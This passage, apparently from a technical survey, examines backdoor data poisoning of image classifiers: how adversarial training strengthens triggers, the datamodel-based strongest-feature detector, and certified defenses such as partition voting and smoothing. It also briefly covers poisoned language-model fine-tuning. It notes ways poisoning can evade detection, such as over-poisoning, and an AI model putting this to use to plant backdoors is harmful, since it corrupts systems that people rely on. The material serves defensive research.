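| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attacker poisoned 5% of the training data, which a NeurIPS reviewer noted is half of the target class on CIFAR-10. The effect also occurred at 1%, where adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% to 88.9%.

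Weng and colleagues explain this by arguing that the sticker is a robust feature. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255, which is enough to reverse faint patterns but not to erase a sticker. The network can no longer use many faint features that would have helped it recognise the target class, so it relies more on the features that remain, including the sticker. This matches the calculation above, in which a patch stays useful if the adversary can make only small changes.

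The person overseeing the paper's review also preferred this description of the finding in the NeurIPS meta-review. On this reading, the main result is that robust networks rely on different features than ordinary ones, and so more readily learn triggers that agree with the label. "Trade-off" suggests more generally that security against one attack reduces security against the other.

Weng and colleagues regard triggers that remove the blue from a small region of the image as non-robust because people hardly notice them, yet they found that adversarial training raised these triggers' success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The formal definition may resolve this complication. Setting a blue value of 120 to zero changes it by 120, far more than the permitted 8, so the trigger can be robust for the purposes of training even if a person barely sees it.

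A shift to robust features is probably not the whole explanation, because in some experiments the backdoor became much stronger while robust accuracy hardly changed. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Weng and colleagues report testing a penalty that makes a network's output less sensitive to its input. On CIFAR-10, a weak penalty raised robust accuracy only from 0% to 0.7%, but raised the backdoor's success rate from 45.3% to 80.2%. In the original paper, adding noise-reducing layers to a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training left robust accuracy at 0% and raised the success rate from 64.1% to 99.6%. One reviewer also considered the analysis preliminary and objected that the evidence for the cause was a visualisation of an example image.

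The effect of adversarial training also depends on which alterations the network trains on. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that training with spatial adversarial examples, which distort an image's geometry instead of its pixel values, gives notable protection against common patch triggers. This fits the definitions, since a different Δ makes different features robust. To remove a trigger with adversarial training, a defender has to include changes that disrupt it, which requires an assumption about what the trigger looks like.

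Adversarial training may also affect the traces that detectors look for. Weng and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on clean-label attacks against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. When half of the target class was poisoned, 50.1% of the images removed by spectral signatures and 48.2% of those removed by activation clustering were poisoned. When a tenth of the class was poisoned, the figures were 10.6% and 9.59%. Removing images at random would have done about as well in both cases. Both methods usually did much better on dirty-label attacks against ordinary networks, but that comparison changes both the attack and the training, so it doesn't show which made the poison harder to detect.

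By contrast, a repair method based on Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the network to ignore it, worked better on the adversarially trained networks. With a complex watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% for the dirty-label attack on an ordinary network. The reconstructed watermark was also easier to recognise.

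### Where triggers and non-robust features part ways

Planted triggers and non-robust features differ most clearly in origin. An attacker links a planted trigger to its label, whereas non-robust features predict labels because of how the photographed objects look, with no attacker involved until someone alters a test image. Natural backdoors blur this difference because nobody plants them either.

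Non-robust features and backdoor triggers also differ in whether their correlation with the label holds on clean data. The classifier trained on relabelled images could recognise ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have contained real information about the classes. A planted square contains none, so calling it "useful" without naming the dataset is misleading. An attacker can use a genuine feature as the trigger, such as the cat ears in the earlier example, but doesn't have to.

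The two attacks also require different kinds of access. An attacker usually needs the trained network, or a stand-in for it, to compute an adversarial perturbation. An attacker who poisons data needs access to the training set, but can choose the trigger before the network exists and never has to see the network. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) calls earlier backdoors weaker versions of universal perturbations because a backdoor attacker has to change both the model and the input, while a universal perturbation works on an unmodified model. The paper also describes backdoors that need no change to the input. One makes a classifier rate every film review containing a certain name as positive, so the attacker can wait for someone to write such a review.

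These differences affect the remedy. A defender who finds the 500 images with red squares can remove the correlation by deleting them and retraining. Non-robust features are spread through the whole dataset, so there is no small group of images to delete. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt every training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave a more robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against changes of up to 3 out of 255 rose from 3.7% to 42.2%, compared with 83.2% for adversarial training. Against changes of up to 8 out of 255, it was 2.0%, compared with 61.6%. They found that the network trained on the rebuilt images still used non-robust features.

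## Detecting a trigger as the strongest feature

To remove a backdoor by deleting the poisoned images, a defender first has to find them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this is impossible without some assumption, so they assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. This assumption concerns the trigger's effect on a model, so it covers a red square, a hat or a pattern nobody has thought of yet.

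### How to measure strength

A feature is strong in this sense if one more example of it makes a big difference to the model. A few extra photographs of a rare dog breed quickly improve a classifier on that breed, whereas one more photograph with sky in it changes very little.

Let f(z; S′) be the *margin* on example z of a model trained on the set S′. This is the model's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. A stamped frog has the label "airplane", so a high margin on it means that the backdoor works. For a feature with support Φ(S), the *output function* is

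g(k) = the average of f(z; S′),

taken over examples z in Φ(S) and over random subsets S′ of the training set that contain exactly k examples with the feature but not z itself. Leaving z out ensures that the model hasn't simply memorised it. The feature's *strength* at k is the slope of this function:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Khaddaj and colleagues measured g for the red-square attack by training 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set. They grouped the networks by how many of the 500 stamped images they had trained on. The margin on left-out stamped images rose steadily with that number, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

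A random half contains about 250 of the 500 stamped images, with a standard deviation of about 11. Even with 100,000 networks, nearly every half therefore contains between 200 and 300. The experiment shows the slope of g only in that range.

The formal assumption refers only to this range. Let p be the size of the trigger's support and r the share of the training set in each random subset, which is usually one half. For some δ > 0, every other feature φ with a support of size p must satisfy

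s_trigger(rp) ≥ s_φ(rp) + δ.

### Predicting a network from its training examples

A defender can't compute the trigger's strength directly without knowing which images contain it. Khaddaj and colleagues solve this with *datamodels*, a method that Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, had developed to trace a network's predictions back to its training data. A datamodel for an image z predicts the margin on z by adding up one weight for each training example:

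f(z; S′) ≈ Σ w_z(i), summed over the examples i in S′.

To find the weights, the defender trains many networks on random subsets, records each network's margin on z, and fits a linear regression with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero. The defender can reuse the same networks for every z, so one large pool gives datamodels for all 50,000 training images.

The formula works surprisingly well given that it ignores all interactions between examples. When Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, its predictions had a correlation of over 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on new random halves. The largest weights usually belonged to training images that looked like z.

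The weights also give the strength of any feature. If a subset of fixed size gains an image with the feature, it has to lose one without it. The expected change in the margin on z is therefore the average weight of the images with the feature minus the average weight of the others. Averaging over the support gives

s(rp) ≈ average over z in Φ(S) of [mean of w_z(i) with the feature − mean of w_z(i) without it].

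Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the error is at most C√ε · n^¼, where n is the number of training examples, ε bounds the datamodels' mean squared error, and C is a constant.

### A toy case with six images

Suppose a training set contains a frog, a truck and a horse, each with a red square and the label "airplane". It also contains a real airplane and two nearly identical cats. Each row of the table is an invented datamodel giving the effect of each training image on the margin of the image named at the left. An image has no weight in its own row, because the regression for that row leaves out networks trained on the image.

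| Margin on | Stamped frog | Stamped truck | Stamped horse | Airplane | Cat 1 | Cat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped frog | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stamped truck | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stamped horse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Airplane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Training on one stamped image helps the network classify the others, so there is a block of large numbers where the stamped rows and columns cross. In each stamped row, the average is 8/3 over the stamped columns and 1/3 over the rest, so the red square has a strength of about 2.33. The next strongest set of three, the cats and the airplane, has a strength of 1.11. A defender who knew that three images were poisoned would pick the right ones.

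A defender who looked for two poisoned images would pick the two cats, which have a strength of 2.5, over any two stamped images, which have a strength of 0.75. This doesn't violate the assumption, which only compares features with equal support. But the answer depends on how many images are poisoned, which the defender doesn't know.

### Searching for the largest block

For a general table W with one row and one column per training image, finding the strongest feature of size p means choosing the set T of p images that maximises

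Σ W_ij over i and j in T − (p/n) · Σ W_ij over i in T and all j.

The first sum is the total of the block. The second corrects for images whose margins depend heavily on the training set in general. Such *maximum-sum submatrix* problems are NP-hard, and a commercial solver took several days on a simplified version of a single one. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore use an approximate search:

1. Choose a size k from 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 5,120.
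2. Start with a random set of k images. Swap one image in the set for one outside it, always choosing the swap that raises the total most, until no swap helps.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of the ten sizes.
4. Let each search give out one point, split equally among the images it ended with, and add up each image's points.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, usually the top 10%, and train a new network on the rest.

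If the defender combines ten sizes, they don't have to guess p, but this doesn't solve the problem with the cats. If a search of size two and a search of size three each found the best set of its size, each cat would get 1/2 a point and each stamped image 1/3.

### What the guarantee requires

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned images are the unique best set of size p if δ > 2pC√ε · n^¼. With 500 stamped images out of 50,000, δ would have to exceed about 15,000 · C√ε, so the datamodels would have to be extremely accurate.

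Another difficulty is that the definition counts any yes-or-no property as a feature, so any set of distinct images is the support of some feature. The feature closest in strength to the trigger is then one whose support is 499 stamped images and one clean image. If all stamped images have the same weight for each other and all other weights are zero, this feature has 99.6% of the trigger's strength, so δ can be at most 0.4% of the trigger's strength.

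Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one would want to allow only certain "valid" features, and say their results need only minor changes to accommodate this. But a defender would then have to decide which properties of a photograph are valid, and an attacker could look for a trigger among the properties the defender excluded.

In practice, mistaking a group that contains nearly all the poisoned images for the full set is harmless, since removing 499 of 500 poisoned images is usually enough to disable the backdoor. Natural groups of images that share a stronger feature than the trigger are a more serious problem, and only experiments can show how often they occur.

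### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector on four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. Each trigger was either a small pattern in a corner, such as a single black pixel or a 3-by-3 black square, or a set of three patterns, one of which was added to each poisoned training image. For each attack, they trained 100,000 copies of ResNet-9, a small and fast image classifier, which took about a day on 16 GPUs.

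"Strength AUROC" in the table measures how well the trigger's estimated strength at each image separates poisoned from clean images, and "score AUROC" measures the same for the detector's final scores. An AUROC of 100 means perfect separation, and 50 is no better than guessing. "Triggered accuracy" is the share of test images with the trigger that the network still classifies correctly.

| Setting | Attack | Poison | Strength AUROC | Score AUROC | Clean accuracy, before → after | Triggered accuracy, before → after |
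|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 99.9 | 94.3 | 86.64 → 85.05 | 19.90 → 85.06 |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 60.9 | 92.25 | 86.67 → 83.39 | 12.92 → 83.13 |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 98.0 | 74.4 | 86.39 → 84.82 | 49.57 → 84.11 |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 97.7 | 80.2 | 86.23 → 84.64 | 10.67 → 83.72 |
| 5 | Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 99.9 | 93.4 | 86.89 → 83.82 | 75.58 → 83.72 |
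| 6 | Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 99.9 | 93.2 | 87.11 → 84.88 | 41.89 → 84.79 |
| 7 | Clean-label, plain | 5% | 97.0 | 91.1 | 87.02 → 84.19 | 71.68 → 84.02 |
| 8 | Clean-label, plain | 10% | 98.3 | 95.5 | 86.94 → 84.81 | 52.08 → 84.66 |

The poison percentages for the clean-label attacks may refer to the target class and not the whole training set. Ten percent of the CIFAR-10 training set is 5,000 images, which is all of one class, and a network that had seen airplanes only with a trigger would probably do badly on airplanes without one.

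The defense worked in every setting. Retrained networks classified images with the trigger almost as well as images without it, though clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In setting 1, the defender removed 5,000 images to get rid of 750 poisoned ones, so at least 4,250 of the removed images were clean. In setting 2, Khaddaj and colleagues removed 20% of the training set because they knew it contained more poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

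The strength AUROC overstates how well the detector works, because Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the trigger's strength using the list of poisoned images, which a defender doesn't have. The detector computes its scores without that list, and the AUROC of those scores is much lower in settings 3 and 4. The attacks still failed in those settings after retraining, presumably because too few poisoned images were left.

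Khaddaj and colleagues also take the high AUROCs for strength as evidence that the trigger is the strongest feature. However, these AUROCs only show that poisoned images depend on other poisoned images more than clean images do. They don't measure the trigger's strength relative to other features, so a feature shared by a group of natural images could be stronger.

### Comparison with four other defenses

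The next table gives attack success rates after each defense. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were described earlier, and SPECTRE is a later outlier detector that also uses a network's activations. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), mentioned earlier, assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones. The table has no SPECTRE results for settings 2 and 4.

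| Setting | No defense | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.94% | 88.26% | 87.67% | 73.78% | 0.70% | 0.81% |
| 2 | 96.38% | 96.32% | n/a | 95.40% | 0.67% | 1.44% |
| 3 | 50.49% | 51.33% | 55.68% | 10.44% | 0.58% | 1.18% |
| 4 | 99.21% | 99.02% | n/a | 95.85% | 0.75% | 2.30% |
| 5 | 15.66% | 5.35% | 7.66% | 0.80% | 0.71% | 0.92% |
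| 6 | 58.57% | 45.44% | 46.78% | 0.67% | 0.66% | 0.77% |
| 7 | 26.09% | 23.64% | 18.48% | 9.17% | 9.90% | 3.56% |
| 8 | 50.62% | 44.82% | 44.14% | 24.72% | 26.07% | 3.42% |

On the dirty-label attacks, the strongest-feature detector clearly beats the three methods that look for outliers among activations. ISPL does slightly better still in settings 1 to 6, and it keeps more clean accuracy in all eight settings. The strongest-feature detector has a substantial advantage over ISPL only in settings 7 and 8, where the attacker drew the trigger on correctly labelled images without distorting them. Such images do help a network recognise the target class, contrary to ISPL's assumption. The strongest-feature detector is therefore useful because it keeps working when the type of attack changes, even though it is not the best defense against every type.

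### When more poison hides the trigger

The most informative failure is in setting 2, where the strength AUROC was 60.9. The attacker had stamped 2,500 images, so a random half of the training set contained about 1,250. This was more than the networks needed to learn the trigger, so their margin on stamped images no longer depended on how many they were trained on. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, even though the attack succeeded 96.38% of the time.

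Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random 30% subsets, each with about 750 stamped images. The strength rose and the AUROC jumped to 99.3. They also used these smaller subsets for the detector's scores in setting 2.

Seddik and Seddik find a similar levelling-off in their one-neuron model. In its linear version, the success of a hidden trigger depends on the poison fraction multiplied by the square of the trigger's length. If the class centres are 2 standard deviations from zero, raising this product from 2 to 8 increases the success rate from 60% to 95%, but raising it from 8 to 32 adds only 4 points. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows that, for a family of simple classifiers, attack success peaks at a certain trigger size and then falls as the trigger grows.

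Setting 2 also shows a gap in the argument for the assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues reason that g(0) must be small, since a model trained without poison should not respond to the trigger, and that g(p) must be large if the attack works. By the mean value theorem, the slope must then be large somewhere in between. For whole numbers, this follows from

s(0) + s(1) + … + s(p − 1) = g(p) − g(0),

so at least one s(k) is no smaller than (g(p) − g(0))/p. But the detector measures the slope only near k = rp. Suppose the margin rises evenly from −5 to 5 over the first 1,000 stamped images and then stays at 5 up to 2,500. The slope is 0.01 at k = 750 and zero at k = 1,250, so a defender who trains on random halves sees nothing. The argument also doesn't show that the trigger's slope is larger than that of every other feature, even where it is large.

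An attacker who knows about the detector could therefore add more poison than the attack needs. An attack with barely enough poison might also escape detection if half of the poisoned images are too few to have any effect. The defender can try several subset sizes, but each size requires training a new pool of networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained 1.5 million networks for subsets of 10%, five times as many as for subsets of 50%. The defender would also have to work out which size to trust. Khaddaj and colleagues could see that subsets of 50% were failing because they knew which images they had poisoned.

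### Natural features that are stronger than the trigger

The detector might mistakenly remove images of a rare dog breed, the example Khaddaj and colleagues use to explain strength. Small groups of natural images can have a large effect on a network. Ilyas and colleagues studied 300 random CIFAR-10 test images and found that for about a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images made networks misclassify the test image. If a search settles on such a group, its images get high scores, and removing them may leave the network without its only examples of something unusual.

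Khaddaj and colleagues reply that if some other feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a more effective trigger, so a defense would have no reason to single out the planted one. This is a good reply for features like the tennis ball, because a defender who wants a model that nobody can manipulate should care about a yellow circle that makes the model classify any picture as a tennis ball, whether or not an attacker planted that feature.

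But a strong feature need not work as a trigger. Strength measures how much the examples with a feature help the network classify other examples with that feature, whereas a trigger has to make the network change its label for images from other classes. The two are nearly the same in a dirty-label attack with randomly chosen images, because the stamped images are a random sample of all classes. But 50 near-identical photographs of a rare bird can share a strong feature, because each helps the network a lot in classifying the others, and still contain nothing that an attacker could add to a picture of a truck to make the network label it a bird.

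The reply also doesn't account for the attacker's goal. A stronger natural feature might only lead to a label the attacker has no use for, and removing that feature would leave the more dangerous planted trigger in place.

Every training set has a strongest feature, even one that nobody has attacked. The detector ranks images but has no threshold for deciding whether there was an attack, so a defender who uses it on clean CIFAR-10 still deletes 5,000 images. All eight settings contained an attack. The method is therefore useful only for cleaning a dataset that the defender already distrusts, and it lowers accuracy by a few points.

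### Tests of the idea and cheaper versions

If effective triggers are strong features, more effective backdoors should be easier to detect. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found this for detectors that use a network's internal features (*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, 2024). On CIFAR-10, detection performance had a correlation of 0.71 with how much a trigger changed the most affected neurons, although this is not the same as feature strength. When they weakened two attacks by using less poisoned data and fainter triggers, the average area under the ROC curve fell from about 0.98 to about 0.7.

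Zhang and colleagues then deliberately strengthened the backdoor by training the network used for detection with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. This increased the trigger's effect on the neurons that responded to it most, and the detectors found more of the poisoned images. A defender can therefore make a trigger stronger without knowing what it looks like.

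Datamodels require retraining a network many times, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) calls methods that do this computationally prohibitive even for moderately large models. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest in a blog post that other attribution methods, such as TRAK, could replace datamodels. TRAK approximates a trained network by a linear model and compares compressed gradients, so it needs only a few trained networks. According to *TRAK* (2023), it predicts the effect of training data about as well as datamodels while using over 100 times less computation on average.

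*MAGIC* (2025) is more accurate still. It differentiates through the whole training run to compute how a prediction would change if the weight of each training example changed slightly. But it needs a separate pass through training for every prediction, so the table that the detector searches would need 50,000 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates many rows of such a table from a few passes. For 500 test images and a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the relative error of the reconstructed table was 0.49 with 50 passes and 0.16 with 100.

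This could suit the detector, because a block of similar large weights is a simple pattern that a rough reconstruction may preserve. But Chen and colleagues did not test their method on poisoned data, and their largest experiments covered 1,000 test images. MAGIC and its less compute-intensive version also measure the effect of small changes to the full training set. That set may contain more poison than a successful attack needs, and the trigger's measured strength would then be close to zero, as in setting 2. A defender could avoid this by applying the method to networks trained on smaller subsets.

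Methods that need less computation may also measure something slightly different. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by their exact effects on the loss of a small image classifier. The ranking changed considerably when they instead measured effects on the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class, which Khaddaj and colleagues use. A defender who switches to a method that tracks the loss may therefore find a different "strongest" feature.

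Results from language models are mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 instructions, 5% of them poisoned with the prefix "TY". Methods that compare gradients were consistently poor at finding the poisoned examples, while a new method that also uses the model's internal representations found them with nearly 100% precision. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions, an older gradient-based method, worked well with one trigger but became much less accurate as the number of different triggers grew.

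Both experiments started from a prompt that had already set off the backdoor and traced the behaviour back to the training data. This is easier than Khaddaj and colleagues' task, because their detector has to find the poisoned examples before anyone has seen the trigger work.

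## Certified defenses, which do not need the distinction

A defender can also leave the poisoned images in the training set and limit the effect of any small group of images. A certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget, usually a number of training examples, can change a given prediction. If no 50 examples can change a prediction, it doesn't matter whether an attacker stamped them, a faulty camera marked them, or they are ordinary photographs of cats in hats. The defense doesn't have to tell these cases apart, so the no-free-lunch theorem for detectors doesn't limit it. The argument about two histories still applies, but here the result is lower accuracy.

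### Voting over separate parts of the data

The best-known method of this type comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA). It works as follows:

1. Compute a number from each training example. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide this number by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k partitions. The number depends only on the example itself, so an attacker can't move it to another partition by adding or removing other examples.
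3. Train one classifier on each partition. Sort the images first and fix the random numbers, so that the same partition always produces the same classifier.
4. Let all k classifiers vote on a test input and output the label with the most votes. In a tie, the label with the lower class number wins.

Adding or removing one training example changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote. That vote can move from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The *certified radius*, the number of changes that provably can't alter the result, is therefore about half the gap:

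r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two labels, and n₂ counts as one higher if the runner-up would win a tie.

Suppose a defender splits CIFAR-10 into 250 partitions of about 200 images each and trains one classifier on each partition. For a picture of a frog with a red square, 160 classifiers vote "frog", 60 vote "airplane" and 30 vote for other labels. After 49 changed votes, "frog" still leads by at least 111 to 109. After 50, the two labels could tie, and "airplane" would win because ties go to the lower class number and "airplane" is class 0. The radius is therefore 49. It would be 50 if "frog" had the lower number.

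Altering an image counts as two changes, because the attacker removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different partition. A radius of 49 therefore covers 49 added images but only 24 altered ones.

The defender can compute the radius from the poisoned training set, because the theorem covers any two training sets that differ by at most r examples. If the attacker changed at most r examples, training on the original data would have given the same prediction.

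However, the guarantee compares two ensembles on the same input. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that DPA protects against backdoors only if the trigger would fail on a model trained without poison. The yellow circle that makes models predict "tennis ball" does not meet this condition. An ensemble could classify a stamped dog as a tennis ball with a large certified radius, because it learned to do so from hundreds of genuine photographs. DPA limits what an attacker can add by poisoning but does not protect against natural triggers.

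### Rare features lose their influence too

If a prediction has a certified radius of 49, deleting up to 49 training images cannot change it. The prediction therefore can't depend on a feature that appears in 49 or fewer training images, whether that feature is a trigger stamped on 40 images or a rare dog breed with 40 photographs. This argument doesn't rely on partitions, so it applies to any certificate that covers deletions.

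Predictions with a smaller radius can still depend on rare features. Up to 40 of the 250 classifiers train on the 40 photographs of the rare breed, and their votes could decide the prediction if the other classifiers disagree among themselves. But nearly all of those 40 or fewer classifiers would have only one of the photographs, which is usually too little to learn from.

Feldman gives a reason to take this loss seriously in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Datasets of photographs and text typically have a "long tail" of rare and atypical cases, with few examples of each. Feldman argues that this shortage of data is the main obstacle to high accuracy, and that a near-optimal learner may have to memorise individual labels. A learner memorises an example's label if it predicts that label after training on the whole dataset, but probably wouldn't after training without that example.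 For a deterministic method such as DPA, a memorised prediction must therefore have a certified radius of zero, so certifying every prediction against even one deletion would rule out memorisation.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, casts doubt on whether theorems of this type apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help models handle new combinations of features.

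*SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023) describes an obstacle for defenders who want to keep useful rare training examples and discard the rest. A model's prediction on a rare example depends strongly on that example whether it is useful or mislabelled, so defenders can't use this dependence to tell the two apart. Only the useful example helps the model classify some test example correctly.

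In Levine and Feizi's results, accuracy falls as the number of partitions grows. The median radius in the table is the number of changes at which the ensemble still provably classifies half of the test images correctly.

| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
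| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | n/a |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The radius can't exceed k/2, so a large radius requires many partitions. On handwritten digits, a classifier can learn a fair amount from 20 images, and more partitions raise the median radius. On CIFAR-10, more partitions weaken the classifiers so much that the median falls. Ordinary networks classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 correctly, so even 50 partitions reduce accuracy substantially. The table doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy comes from rare features, because smaller training sets also make common features harder to learn.

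These radii are far too small to cover the red-square attack. Its 500 stamped images count as 1,000 changes, more than 100 times the best median for CIFAR-10.

Wang and Feizi tested DPA on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with up to 16 partitions, so the radius could never exceed 8. Training time did not set this limit, since they made each network narrower and trained all 16 in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Classifying 50,000 images took up to two minutes instead of about 15 seconds.

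### Whether a better method could avoid the loss

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to classify a given input correctly, no defense with a training set of N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones. DPA would come within a constant factor of this limit if it used the most efficient learner, because N/n partitions of n examples each allow a radius of up to half of N/n.

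Part of their case for the conjecture is a quantitative version of the argument about two histories. Let U and V be two possible distributions of clean data that require different answers on the same test image, and let δ be the total variation distance between them. A learner needs on the order of 1/δ examples to tell U from V. An attacker who alters, on average, a fraction δ of the examples in a sample from U can make it look exactly like a sample from V.

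Suppose the blurred animals in hats from the earlier example make up 0.1% of all photographs, and that they are cats in one world and dogs in another, otherwise identical world. A training set of 50,000 photographs would contain about 50 of them, and an attacker who relabels those can make data from one world look like data from the other. So the rarer a feature is, the fewer relabeled photographs any defense can protect it against.

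Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture in several simple settings. In one, m equally likely inputs have unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise. A training set of N examples contains each input about N/m times, and poisoning on the order of N/m examples is enough to defeat any defense on that input.

If the conjecture is true, the way to improve certificates is to use classifiers that can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by also training the classifiers on altered copies of their images. This doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

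Levine and Feizi get much larger radii when the attacker can change labels but not images. In this version, each classifier learns general features from all the images without their labels, and uses only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, it classified 89.02% of CIFAR-10 correctly and had a median radius of 392 changed labels. It applies to the clean-image attack described earlier, but gives no guarantee against an attacker who stamps red squares on training images.

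### Exact certificates for changed labels

DPA makes the worst-case assumption that one changed example gives an attacker full control of a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change.

The calculation uses a known result about infinitely wide neural networks. With suitable training, such a network's score for a test image is a sum over the training images. Each term is the training image's label (+1 or −1) times the network's measure of similarity between the two images. If the training settings keep each training image's weight fixed regardless of the labels, the best attack is to flip labels one by one, starting with those that contribute most to the current prediction, until the sum changes sign.

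Suppose 80 training images each contribute +1 to the score and 20 contribute −1. The total is 60, and each flip lowers it by 2, so the attacker needs 31 flips to make it negative. If most of the score came from one very similar image, a single flip might be enough. The certificate measures how many examples a prediction depends on.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble with 10 partitions had a median radius of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 partitions. A single network without partitions kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set. A strong guarantee therefore doesn't always require heavy partitioning. But a prediction that stays the same under any 219 label changes still can't depend on the labels of any particular set of 219 images.

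These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, and they cover only changes to labels. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) covers ordinary networks and other kinds of poisoning. For each weight, it calculates a range that must contain the weight's value after training, whatever the permitted attack. This needs no ensemble, but the ranges can become very wide. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier form of the method gave useless bounds after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

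### Smoothing, and the return of assumptions about the trigger

Random noise can replace fixed partitions. The framework of Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample, called a bag, from the training set.
2. Add random noise to each image in the bag, and optionally change some labels at random.
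3. Train a classifier on the bag, add noise to the test image as well, and record the predicted label.
4. Repeat this thousands of times (10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10) and output the most common label.

The noise makes a poisoned training set look much like a clean one. Let τ be the largest total variation distance between the noisy inputs with and without a permitted attack. Each label's share of the votes can then change by at most τ, so the winner stays the same if its lead is more than 2τ.

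For bags without added noise, τ is at most the chance that a bag contains a poisoned image. With 10 poisoned images among 50,000 and bags of 500, that chance is about 9.5%, so a lead of 20 percentage points is enough. With 50 poisoned images, the chance is about 39%, and the lead must be almost 80 points. Rose and Oprea use a broader family of distances, f-divergences, which give tighter results and make it easier to combine several types of noise.

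Their certificates depend on four limits on the attacker:

- the number of training examples the attacker may alter
- how much each altered image may change
- how much each altered label may change
- how much the test image may change.

The last three limits are assumptions about the trigger or the attack. Setting the label limit to zero assumes a clean-label attack, and setting the image limit to zero assumes a clean-image attack. The test limit assumes the trigger is small.

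The limit on image changes improves the certificate only if the changes are very small. Suppose a bag contains one altered image, which the attacker has moved a distance ε by changing its pixels, and the defender adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. The total variation distance is then

2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1,

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a value. With σ = 0.5, the value Rose and Oprea used in this experiment on MNIST, the distance is 0.68 for ε = 1 and 0.95 for ε = 2. At ε = 2, the noise hides almost nothing. Their results fit this calculation, as the certificate was much stronger for changes of size 1 than for unlimited changes, but nearly the same for changes of size 2.

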